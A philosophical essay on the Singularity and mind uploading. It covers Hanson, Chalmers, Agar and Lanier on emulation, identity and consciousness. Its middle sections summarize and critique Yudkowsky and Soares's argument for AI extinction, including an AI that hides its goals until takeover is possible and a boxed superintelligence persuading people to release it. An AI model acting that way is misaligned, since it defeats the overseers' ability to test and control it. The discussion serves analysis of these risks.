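Editing is the only one of these methods that would change the individual mind, and the most speculative. But uploads would not need to become strongly superhuman themselves if they could build an AI that was. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably help a great deal in finding an extendible method, since fast or numerous uploads could work on the problem and researchers could study the brain in simulation.

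Hanson thinks superhuman AI would take longer to follow emulation than most people suppose. In his blog post, he imagines that emulation arrives when ordinary AI research is halfway to human level, with ten doublings of the economy still to go. The uploads would experience at least ten centuries in that time, which he considers a whole age of history. Only ten calendar months would pass, or perhaps twenty if half the growth came from making more uploads rather than from new ideas. For people living at ordinary speed, the dispute is therefore about whether superhuman AI would follow emulation almost immediately or within a couple of years. Either would be fast enough for uploading to count as a sufficient route to a Singularity.

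### Whether emulation should come before AI

Some people concerned about AI safety have wished for uploads to come first. The basic reason, given by Chalmers, is that an AI made from a human being would probably share that person's basic values, and a world of such minds would at least be more familiar than one run by nonhuman AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg, considers a more specific plan, in which researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would upload themselves and work at high speed. They could then try to solve alignment before anyone built a dangerous AI, and they might be more trustworthy than a language model doing the same research.

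*A world of competing human emulations*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and presents a society of uploads as a desirable future in itself. One critic objected that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. The reply was that people would put a massive effort into planning for this once uploading looked practical. Another objection was that some people have terrible values, and a perfect upload of such a person would be as dangerous as a badly designed AI.

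Hanson's economics raises a problem even if the first uploads are decent people. He expects competition to favor uploads who will work for the least money, who value life even when it is hard, and who do not much mind when a copy of themselves ends. After many rounds of copying, such uploads would make up most of the population. Some human once held their values, but most people might not share them. The early uploads might be able to prevent this with laws about copying, which gives them another reason to plan before they start.

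Uploading also raises the question of what people would owe to the uploads. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. Uploads would be an especially clear case, since copied researchers would be people, and some might not want to spend centuries of subjective time on someone else's emergency.

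The main objection to pursuing emulation first is that the attempt might bring unsafe AI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, written after a 2025 report on the state of the field, accepts that a true human upload would be very helpful. But it argues that researchers would discover some of the brain's methods long before they could reproduce a whole person, and AI developers could use each one as soon as it became known. The author thinks solving almost all of the problem would be great, but solving 5 to 95 percent of it would be quite bad. A secret project could avoid this in principle, but the author doubts that one large enough to succeed would stay secret.

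The same post criticizes using machine learning to fill gaps in what scientists know about neurons. The result might act like a particular person for 30 seconds and then gradually stop resembling them, because it would learn by methods no human brain uses. The more of the mind that came from machine learning, the less reason there would be to expect it to have human values.

In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that a project aimed at complete human uploads would produce dangerous knowledge on the way, but he defended narrower research that maps the brain's wiring without trying to run it. He is most interested in the regions behind innate drives, such as compassion, because they might show how to give an AI good motives. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterize only about ten a year, so covering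 them all would take centuries at the present pace. The post's author was not persuaded, and replied that safety researchers had often accepted a little progress toward dangerous AI in exchange for a lot of insight, with bad results.

Both sides of that exchange assume that emulation research could affect events in time. *Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that uploads seem a long way off while AI might be very near, though its author hopes that before uploads arrive, the neuroscience might lead to better links between brains and computers. The 2026 memo is more pessimistic. Its author expects human-level AI to arrive first and to be far cheaper than uploads, so uploads would make a difference only if governments had agreed to stop developing AI and the agreement held long enough for someone to scan a brain. The memo puts the probability of this at roughly 1 percent, multiplying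 a 10 percent chance that uploads would be useful at all by a 10 percent chance that world politics would permit such a halt.

The values of uploads are a reason to want them first, but that preference is useful only to people who can choose the order. In 1994, Hanson could reasonably treat the order as an open question. His later estimate that ordinary AI research would need two to four more centuries has held up poorly, and a reader commented under his blog post that it was "past time to declare that this post has aged badly."

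### Other ways to reach the same place

Hanson's argument is conditional throughout, starting with the "If" in his title. He thought AI was possible but would probably be harder than emulation. He advised readers to prepare their savings in the same way in case AI came first, and he expected the age of uploads to end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete with them.

Chalmers gives a good reason to think that copying a brain is not the only way to produce intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without a brain to copy or any foresight. Unless evolution relied on extraordinary luck or on something no machine can reproduce, people should be able to do the same deliberately and much faster. He suggests they might use artificial evolution, or machine learning, in which a system gains its abilities through training. Unlike emulation, both methods are probably extendible,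 so engineers who reached human-level intelligence with either one could use the same method to go further.

A successful emulation would strengthen this argument. It would prove that a computer can do everything a human brain does, removing one of the main doubts about building a mind by other means. Anyone arguing that uploading is necessary for the Singularity would have to explain why a computer could run a copied mind but never one that engineers had trained or designed.

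If the memo's order of events is correct, human emulation would arrive only after AI had taken over the analysis of brain scans and much of the research on neurons. Contrary to the usual story, a Singularity would then make uploading possible, although uploading could have started one if it had come earlier.

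## What could happen to people who are not uploaded

If a Singularity comes before uploading does, everyone alive at the time will still have a biological brain. Several things could happen to them, and in some cases they would live fairly well. Lanier allows only two outcomes, uploading or annihilation, so in his account these people could only be annihilated.

### Four options

Chalmers sees four options for people in a world with machines more intelligent than any human: "extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration." Under isolation, people go on living but have little or nothing to do with the machines, perhaps because one group or both inhabit a virtual world. Under inferiority, people and machines share a world and interact, but people are the lesser party. Under integration, people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and enhancing the emulations.

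What Lanier calls annihilation is extinction, and uploading is one form of integration. He leaves out isolation, inferiority, and forms of integration that keep the living brain, such as Kurzweil's merger. Outcomes could also differ between people. For example, a few thousand might upload and enhance themselves while some religious communities lived separately and machines ruled everyone else.

Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks isolation would blind people to progress elsewhere, and that inferiority would make their lives much less significant, although it might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. These are reasons to dislike isolation and inferiority, but they don't show that either is unlikely.

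He does give a reason to doubt that isolation would last. He considers a plan to keep early AI systems inside a virtual world until researchers know they are safe. People would at least have to observe the systems to benefit from them, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could almost certainly persuade someone to let it out. People could therefore stay isolated from a superintelligence only while it had no reason to interfere. It might well have one, since machines in the physical world could compete with people for space and energy.

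In 1993, Vinge asked what people would want if they could design the Singularity to suit themselves. He wrote that they would become their own successors, and that those who chose to stay unaltered would receive "benign treatment" and might even seem to be the masters of "godlike slaves." He presented these as his most extravagant hopes, not as a forecast. In the same paper, he called extinction one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, and he suggested thinking about how people treat animals.

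It is not obvious why the stronger party would be kind. Vinge paraphrased Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He loved the idea but said most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains. But kindness might take very little of the superior's time. Vinge imagined a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. Even a slight motive might be enough for such a machine to look after people.

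### The argument that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not have even that slight motive. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the strongest case that humanity would be annihilated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded and where Soares is president, makes much the same case in *The Problem*. The journalist Jakub Kraus summarizes and criticizes the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The book's argument has five main premises.

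1. Someone will build a superintelligence unless governments prevent it. Companies are trying to, they expect to profit, and they can use AI to speed up the research. Nothing in physics limits machines to human intelligence. MIRI points out that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human.

2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. It need not have feelings to do so. The chess program Stockfish defends its queen and changes its plans when an opponent interferes, because moves like these win games. Long projects in the real world also require getting around obstacles, so companies that train AI to complete them are training it to be persistent.

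3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended. Engineers don't write the behavior of a modern AI line by line. They use an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored creatures that survived and reproduced but ended up with people who crave ice cream.

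4. Almost any unintended goal would lead it to do things that kill people. More resources and more control help with nearly every goal, and people use resources and might build a rival machine. MIRI adds that rapidly multiplying machinery could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. If AIs don't care about people at all, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect."

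5. People would lose the conflict. As a minimum, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week.

If all five premises are true, people who had uploaded would die along with everyone else. Uploads would run on computers that use electricity, and a machine taking cities apart for materials would have no reason to spare the data centers. Lanier, by contrast, presents uploading and annihilation as alternatives.

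Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what a superintelligence would do, not defining the Singularity. If someone built a superintelligence and it left everybody alive, they would have been wrong about its behavior, but Vinge would still say a Singularity had occurred. They also limit their claim to machines built with something like today's techniques and understanding. MIRI expects that safer methods exist in principle but doubts that researchers will find them in time.

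Kraus questions the third premise's comparison with evolution because AI developers can watch over the process and stop it from time to time to run tests and make changes, while evolution had no engineer to do this. Developers can also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on an AI too weak to take over cannot show what a stronger one would do when it had the chance. MIRI compares such tests to trying to learn whether a politician would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know someone is watching.

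Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that could defeat humanity. If abilities increase in small steps, developers will always have tested something nearly as capable. That is a good answer if misaligned AIs behave badly in small ways first. It is weaker if they hide their goals, because an AI could wait for the step at which a takeover first becomes possible and then suddenly change its behavior. Developers would need some way to detect concealment.

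Other critics attack the fourth premise. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly kind* argues that people care a little about what cows want, even though cows are powerless, and don't kill them for arbitrarily trivial reasons. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for never properly explaining why humans keep monkeys around. A superintelligence with similarly slight concern for people might let them live, since this would take only a tiny fraction of its resources.

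*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, responds that niceness is not a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the same site, adds that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. MIRI's example is that people stopped trading with horses after inventing the car and turned the surplus ones into glue.

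The comparison with animals is less comforting than the critics suggest. People keep monkeys around, but they also cut down the forests monkeys live in. A machine with a slight concern for humanity might preserve a few people, or many in conditions they would hate. Still, these outcomes are different from extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to rule them out to justify their claim that everyone would die.

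Kraus also doubts the fifth premise, because intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could protect their systems better, and simpler AI programs could monitor a powerful one for signs of plotting. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some on the human side. MIRI accepts that a civilization thinking 10,000 times faster could not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects such a civilization to find ways to do fewer experiments.

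The book describes a takeover largely through a story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Its developers do no real safety testing, and when Sable starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible. A system can also be excellent at mathematics without being able to plan and carry out a takeover.

The Reason review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This is partly right, because they define superintelligence as surpassing humans at planning and plotting, among other things, so it is no surprise that it wins. But the definition does not include wanting to harm anyone or having goals that would lead to harm, so they need a separate argument for that, which they give.

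The experts' estimates are far apart. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not take strong action soon. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example between 1 and 40 percent. A simple calculation shows how confident a person has to be to agree with MIRI. If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is

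0.8^5 = 0.33.

To reach 90 percent overall, each premise would need a probability of about 98 percent. This calculation favors the optimists by treating the danger as a single event. Companies might build many superintelligences, and one hostile machine could be enough to kill everyone. A one-in-three chance of everyone dying would be horrifying, but it would still leave a two-in-three chance that at least some people would survive, which Lanier's sentence mostly ignores.

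### Living without influence

People could also lose control of their world without any machine attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this might happen even if AI improved slowly and no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. They note that consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, and that pay for labor stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

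If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide. People stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes them even less useful. Workers no longer receive most of the income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The companies that benefit can spend their profits on influencing public opinion and laws, including those meant to protect human workers.

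Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people receive 90 percent of all income today, and that the economy then grows a thousandfold while their own income grows tenfold. They would be ten times richer, but their share would be

90% × 10 / 1,000 = 0.9%.

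In relative disempowerment, people might hold only 0.9 percent of resources and still all have an excellent house and doctor, but they would have almost no say in what machines did with the rest. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could slowly lead to human extinction.

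*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, describes a milder outcome as likely. AIs that cared at least slightly about human welfare could let people live well on relatively few resources, but people would permanently lose the chance to control more than a tiny part of the universe. This is like the benign treatment Vinge described, except that people would not appear to be in charge.

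One objection is that people can have influence without working. Retired people in democracies vote, and politicians are careful not to offend them. However, retired people live in countries that still depend on other people's labor. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human labor, so history provides no direct test of their argument.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that scenarios like this one assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A war or a popular revolt could interrupt it. But an interruption early enough to protect people's influence might also prevent the Singularity, so this objection offers little reassurance about what would happen to people after one.

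Uploading alone would not solve the problem. An upload with ordinary human abilities would compete with the same AI systems for the same work, and might cost far more to run. To regain influence through their own abilities, people would have to become much more capable after uploading.

### Uploading as a way to keep up

The best argument that people need uploading is Chalmers's claim that, in the long run, they will probably have to give up their biological brains to match nonbiological systems.

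Physical limits are the main reason to expect that people who are not uploaded would think more slowly than uploads. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 meters per second, while electronic signals can travel at up to 300 million. Connecting the brain to a computer helps only with the parts of thinking that the computer takes over. If one hundredth of a person's thinking time still depended on neurons, and the rest had to wait for them, that person could never think more than 100 times as fast as before, however good the computer was.

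Kurzweil could reply that after enough expansion the neurons would do so little of the work that the computer would not need to wait for them, which would remove the limit. But that person would then have given up the biological brain for most practical purposes, even if it was still alive, so Chalmers would be nearly right.

His claim is only about what people must do to match the machines. The machines would advance just as fast if people did not try to keep up.

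People might decide not to upload if they could trust those who had. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar discusses whether enhanced and unenhanced people could share a society. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worried that democracy depends on citizens being roughly equal, and asked what would happen to political rights if some people were in effect born to rule others. The transhumanist James Hughes answered that a society can give everyone equal rights despite large differences in power.

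Agar thinks Hughes might be right as long as the differences in ability are moderate and stay about the same. He sees little chance of a lasting agreement between people whose abilities hardly change and uploads whose abilities grow exponentially. If he is right, uploading would help some people keep up while leaving everyone else worse off.

Vinge suggested that people would have a reason to enhance their minds even without competition, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop." But he also wondered what sympathy a vastly enlarged mind would have for the person it used to be. Chalmers is more hopeful. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that the original person survives if engineers improve the mind one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last.

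### Whether the upload would be the same person

Uploading lets a person keep up only if the upload is that person, and Gubrud thinks it would be just a copy. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive.

The answer may depend on the method.

| Method | What happens to the brain | Reason to think the person survives | Reason for doubt |
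|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Technicians destroy it to scan it | The upload has the person's memories and character | The same upload would seem to be a copy if the brain had survived |
| Gradual | Artificial parts replace it little by little | No single replacement seems enough to kill anyone | The person might die by degrees |
| Nondestructive | It goes on working | The person might survive in two places | The original is still there, with a better claim to be the person |

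Chalmers gives one argument for each side, and the pessimistic one begins with nondestructive uploading. Suppose technicians upload Dave and leave his body unharmed, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave is not Dave. Destroying Dave's brain would not change anything about DigiDave, so it is hard to see how it could turn him into Dave. On this view, destructive uploading kills the person who is uploaded.

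An optimist could say that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them, which would be BioDave if he exists and otherwise DigiDave. Oddly, whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happens to a different body. Chalmers thinks the optimist has a better reply, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of surgeons putting the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies. Neither of the resulting people could be strictly identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other, but the original might survive as both in the sense that matters. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave.

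The optimistic argument begins with gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, nothing biological is left.

1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the person at the end is the same person as Dave at the beginning.
3. Therefore, Dave survives as an upload.

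Someone who denies that Dave survives each replacement has to say which one killed him. Chalmers then divides the replacements into smaller ones, until the critic has to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. He also speeds up the process. If Dave can survive it over eight years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over a few hours or seconds. At the extreme, everything is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading, so the two arguments reach opposite conclusions about the same procedure.

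A familiar weakness of the gradual argument is that small steps do not guarantee survival. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough of them does. Similarly, if surgeons replaced 1 percent of Dave's memories with Napoleon's each month, no single month would seem fatal, but few people would say that Dave was still there at the end. Chalmers's version is stronger because Dave's memories, character and behavior stay the same throughout, and Chalmers supposes that Dave also remains conscious. People who think that these make Dave who he is should accept the conclusion, but those who think that Dave is a living organism should not.

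Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being replaced by a duplicate. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned toward calling this survival and 31 percent toward calling it death. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who held a biological view. The survey did not ask about uploading, which fewer philosophers might have called survival because it also replaces living tissue with a computer.

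Schneider and her fellow philosopher Joseph Corabi raise a different objection to destructive uploading. An uploaded person could be in Australia one moment and in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and they doubt that objects can move like that. Chalmers replies that some do. Yale University moved from one Connecticut town to another in the eighteenth century, and he imagines that this could have happened the moment someone issued a decree. The example shows that some things can jump, but a university is partly a legal arrangement, so officials can change its location by decree, and it is less clear that a person can jump too.

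In the same reply, Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact about who survives. Memory, bodily continuity and continuous consciousness would each really connect an earlier person to a later one, but none would settle whether the earlier person had survived. People might then come to care about their future uploads as they do about their future biological selves, and uploading would be no worse than ordinary survival. He finds this view fairly attractive, although he cannot stop caring about his own future in the usual way.

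Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would be happy to undergo it if the only alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body. He worries the technology will come too late for him. People who die first might have their brains frozen for later scanning, or a superintelligence might try to reconstruct them from their writings, videos and medical records.

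### Agar's wager

Agar argues that people can decide whether to upload without first settling these questions. He begins with the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a locked room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle could follow the rules to give perfect written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by following rules, does not understand anything either. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts, and a person who uploads destructively is committing suicide.

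Agar sets out the possible outcomes in a table modeled on Blaise Pascal's famous wager about believing in God.

| | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | A. You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death |
| You upload and destroy your brain | C. You live, with much greater enhancements | D. You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |

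Agar thinks nobody should treat the chance that Searle is right as negligible, because intelligent people disagree about the question. He does not think Searle is probably right. But in his view, even someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can think should refuse to upload, because D is much worse than B while C is not much better than A.

He expects death to be a greater loss for people in the future than it is today, because medicine may let them live for centuries before anyone perfects uploading. He makes an exception for people with an untreatable fatal illness, who might lose very little.

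To explain why C is not much better than A, Agar compares two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. The average winnings are the same, but most people would prefer the first ticket because a million dollars would buy many of the things they want. Similarly, modest enhancements could bring health, a long life and an easy command of foreign languages. Uploading might make a person a million times more intelligent, but few people have desires that only such intelligence would satisfy. The process might even destroy desires they have now, and Agar thinks most parents would be horrified by the prospect of no longer caring about their children.

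A short calculation shows what his argument requires. Let death have a value of 0, let A stand for the value of living on with a brain, and let C stand for the value of successful uploading. If p is the chance that uploading kills the person, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − p) × C > A.

If p is 20 percent, as in Agar's example, C has to be more than 1.25 times as good as A. Someone who thought life as an upload would be twice as good could rationally accept the risk. A dying patient for whom A was close to zero could accept almost any risk, which agrees with Agar's exception. His argument therefore gives many people a good reason to refuse, but it does not show that uploading is irrational for everyone.

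The value of p also depends on more than Searle's objection, because if the upload is conscious but is a different person, the original still dies. Someone who worries about both possibilities should use a higher figure. Gradual uploading might lower it, though Agar shares Penrose's worry that the patient's mind could fade unnoticed. He compares such a patient to someone with Alzheimer's whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name.

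A further difficulty is that boxes A and B both assume that people who refuse will go on living. Agar himself sees little chance of a stable agreement between uploads and unenhanced people, and he admits that some people will upload even if it is irrational. Let q be the chance that a person who refuses will die for a reason that uploading would have prevented. Uploading is then the better bet when

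(1 − p) × C > (1 − q) × A.

If p is 20 percent and q is 30 percent, uploading is the better choice even when C is no better than A. But q should not include the extinction risk in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the uploads too, so that risk is no reason to upload.

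## Whether living people could verify a Singularity

Agar's wager turns on whether uploads are conscious, a question that the people around them might never be able to answer. Lanier makes a much broader claim, that the living could never verify the Singularity at all. His passage amounts to this argument:

1. A Singularity would either upload or annihilate everyone.
2. In both cases, no living person would remain to confirm it.
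3. Therefore, the living could never verify a Singularity.

### Who would be left to notice

The first step fails if any other outcome is possible, such as the rule of robots in Minsky's story. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of Vinge's talks, reports that Vinge expected superhuman AIs to keep people around as a backup, because human minds can work without huge networks to support them. When his host asked how long AIs might be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it, Vinge answered, "About four hours."

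This is a guess about how machines would reason, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would build itself a better backup. But a risk of extinction is not enough for Lanier's argument, which requires that no living people remain after any possible Singularity.

The second step fails if some people refuse to upload, or if uploading leaves the original person unharmed. In Chalmers's example, BioDave could go home after the procedure and call DigiDave to ask how things were going. Lanier himself writes that if the believers turned out to be correct, "the rest of us would never know," which implies that some people would still be here. They would probably notice that their neighbors had disappeared and that a new superconsciousness had taken over the Earth.

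Living people might also have years to notice a Singularity. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a "soft takeoff" so gradual that people might argue about when it began and ended. Witnesses would then have plenty of evidence but would have trouble agreeing on what to call it. The executives who declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun can look at the same facts as the critics who disagree.

Sudden and total annihilation would leave no witnesses, but that alone doesn't prevent people from predicting it with confidence. If a large enough asteroid were approaching, astronomers could measure its size and orbit, calculate the date of the collision, and be confident of the result. Their confidence would come from a theory of orbits that has passed many tests. A forecast that AI will annihilate everyone deserves less confidence because nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence.

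Lanier's claim about the Rapture has a similar problem. In the paintings he remembers, the virtuous drivers vanish and their cars crash. The people left behind would see the wrecked cars, find relatives missing, and soon live through what he calls "hell on Earth." They might look for other explanations at first, but those would be hard to defend if all the missing people had been devout and disasters followed in the order that preachers had foretold.

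The people on the road could not check where the drivers had gone. An empty car is evidence that someone has left it, but not that the person is in heaven. Uploading could leave outsiders in the same position, able to see that people had left their bodies but not whether anyone had arrived in the computer.

### Whether an upload is conscious

Lanier specifies that uploaded people would remain conscious. People who had not uploaded could test those who had. A widow could ask her uploaded husband about something only the two of them knew. A chess club could see whether an uploaded member still fell for the same traps. If the original person was still alive, researchers could ask the person and the upload the same unexpected question in separate rooms and compare their answers. These tests could show that an upload had someone's memories, skills and temperament, but not that it was conscious.

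Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of other minds. People are directly aware only of their own experiences. They infer that others have experiences too because others behave similarly and have similar bodies and brains. An upload would behave the same way but have no biological brain, so people would have to base the inference on its behavior alone.

More research on the upload's machinery might not show whether it is conscious. Chalmers points out that someone with a complete physical description of a mouse apparently could not tell what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all. He also cites the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about color vision but does not know what it is like to see red. Scientists have no device for detecting consciousness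 in an upload, which Chalmers calls a "consciousness meter."

They would have to rely on theories instead. Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious, while functionalists hold that any system with the right organization is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but replies that nobody knows how neurons can be either, and he knows of no difference in principle that would allow only neurons to be. This is a good answer to someone who finds conscious silicon obviously absurd, but it is not evidence that any particular upload is conscious, because it relies on our equal ignorance about both cases.

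The simplest approach would be to ask the upload. But a faithful copy of a person who said she was conscious would say so too, whether or not it was true. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the consequence exact. Suppose an observer starts out 60 percent sure that an upload is conscious, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a conscious upload and an unconscious one are both certain to say "I'm conscious," then

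new odds = 1.5 × (100% / 100%) = 1.5.

The observer should still be 60 percent sure. The answer would help the technicians check the copy, though. If the original person had always said she was conscious and the upload denied having any experiences, they would know they had made a poor copy.

Gradual replacement might seem more informative, because observers can follow a single person throughout. Chalmers rejects the idea that consciousness would fade along the way. If it instead vanished all at once, a single neuron might have to make the difference between full consciousness and none, which he finds extremely unlikely. He therefore concludes that consciousness would stay.

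This is a serious argument, but not an observation. The patient would behave the same way whichever account was right, as with the button in Moravec's story, so performing the operation would add little to the argument beyond showing that suitable artificial parts were possible. Chalmers assumes they are, and acknowledges that perfect copying would fail if neurons did something no computer could calculate.

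He predicts that partial uploading would nevertheless convince nearly everyone. People would have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who acted as they always had, and doubting their consciousness would come to seem like doubting the consciousness of people of another ethnicity. He is probably right about public opinion. But Lanier, in his essay on thought experiments, warned that people lower their standards to make machines look smart, and he called the question of machine consciousness "undecidable." On Lanier's view, people who all accepted uploads as conscious would have settled how to treat them without finding out whether they were conscious.

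Lanier is right about uploads if verification means proof, but nobody can prove that any other person is conscious either. If verification requires only good reasons, outsiders could have some for believing that an upload is conscious, though weaker ones than they have for other people. This problem concerns only what uploading is like from the inside. Living people could observe whether Minsky's robots ruled the Earth and whether machines could outthink people, regardless of whether the machines felt anything.

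### Verification after death

The upload itself might be able to find out what outsiders cannot. The philosopher of religion John Hick thought that believers might be in a similar position after death. He was answering the logical positivists, who held that a statement about the world has factual meaning only if someone could in principle test it by experience, and that statements about God fail this test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* explains his reply, which he called "eschatological verification" after eschatology, the theological study of last things.

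Hick imagined two people traveling along the same road. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City, and the other believes that it leads nowhere. They meet the same pleasures and hardships and expect the same of the next mile, so nothing on the way can settle their disagreement. But if there is a city, they will both see it when they turn the last corner. Hick concluded that the travelers had disagreed about a fact all along. Christian belief could be confirmed in the same way, by a life after death, but if there is no afterlife, nobody will survive death to discover the mistake.

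Uploading has the same asymmetry. A person who woke up in a computer would know at once that uploads can be conscious, but if they cannot be, nobody would wake up to find out. In a 1960 article reprinted in IAS Exam Portal's *UPSC Mains Philosophy (Optional) Study Kit*, Hick described the core of verification as the removal of ignorance or uncertainty about whether something is true. By that standard, a conscious upload would have verified its own consciousness, but it could not verify that it was the same person as the original, since it would remember the original's life whether or not it was.

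Unlike the travelers in Hick's story, who send no word back after reaching the Celestial City, uploads could talk to the living every day. They could describe their world, answer questions and let engineers inspect their computers. Only their reports of being conscious would be uninformative, as Bayes's rule shows.

Whether uploads are a counterexample to Lanier's conclusion depends on whether they count as "the living." If living requires a biological body, they don't count, but his conclusion is then much less striking than it sounds, because it allows for billions of conscious people who all know that the Singularity has happened. If living means being conscious and leading a life, uploads do count, and they could confirm the Singularity by looking around. Lanier can't easily deny that they could know this, since he describes them as "remaining conscious."

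Hick used his parable to show that Christian belief is factual, and so either true or false, not to give evidence that it is true. Even if Lanier were right that living people could never verify a Singularity, that would not make the forecast meaningless or belief in it an act of faith.

A forecast that AI will kill everyone has the opposite asymmetry from Hick's. Nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true, but if it included a date, anyone alive after that date could refute it.

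### Vinge's dates and symptoms

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely. He kept the same dates in his 2010 notes.

The early date was right, and the late one is four years away. A miss would count heavily against his judgment, though it would not strictly contradict him, because people are sometimes surprised. His standard is also demanding. In 2010 he spoke of creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension," so the event has not occurred if the best people still clearly beat the best machines in even one field.

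Vinge also listed symptoms that people should see as the Singularity approached. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace more quickly. He thought ideas that once took decades to reach the wider culture now took about eighteen months. Other artists would face the same problem with the future as science fiction writers. He had already heard comic book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once technology had made every spectacle ordinary.

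A symptom is useful only if it is more likely when a Singularity is coming than when it isn't. The spread of ideas is weak evidence because the internet would speed it up anyway. Vinge also admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The automation of high-level jobs is better evidence, though it could stop short of superhuman intelligence.

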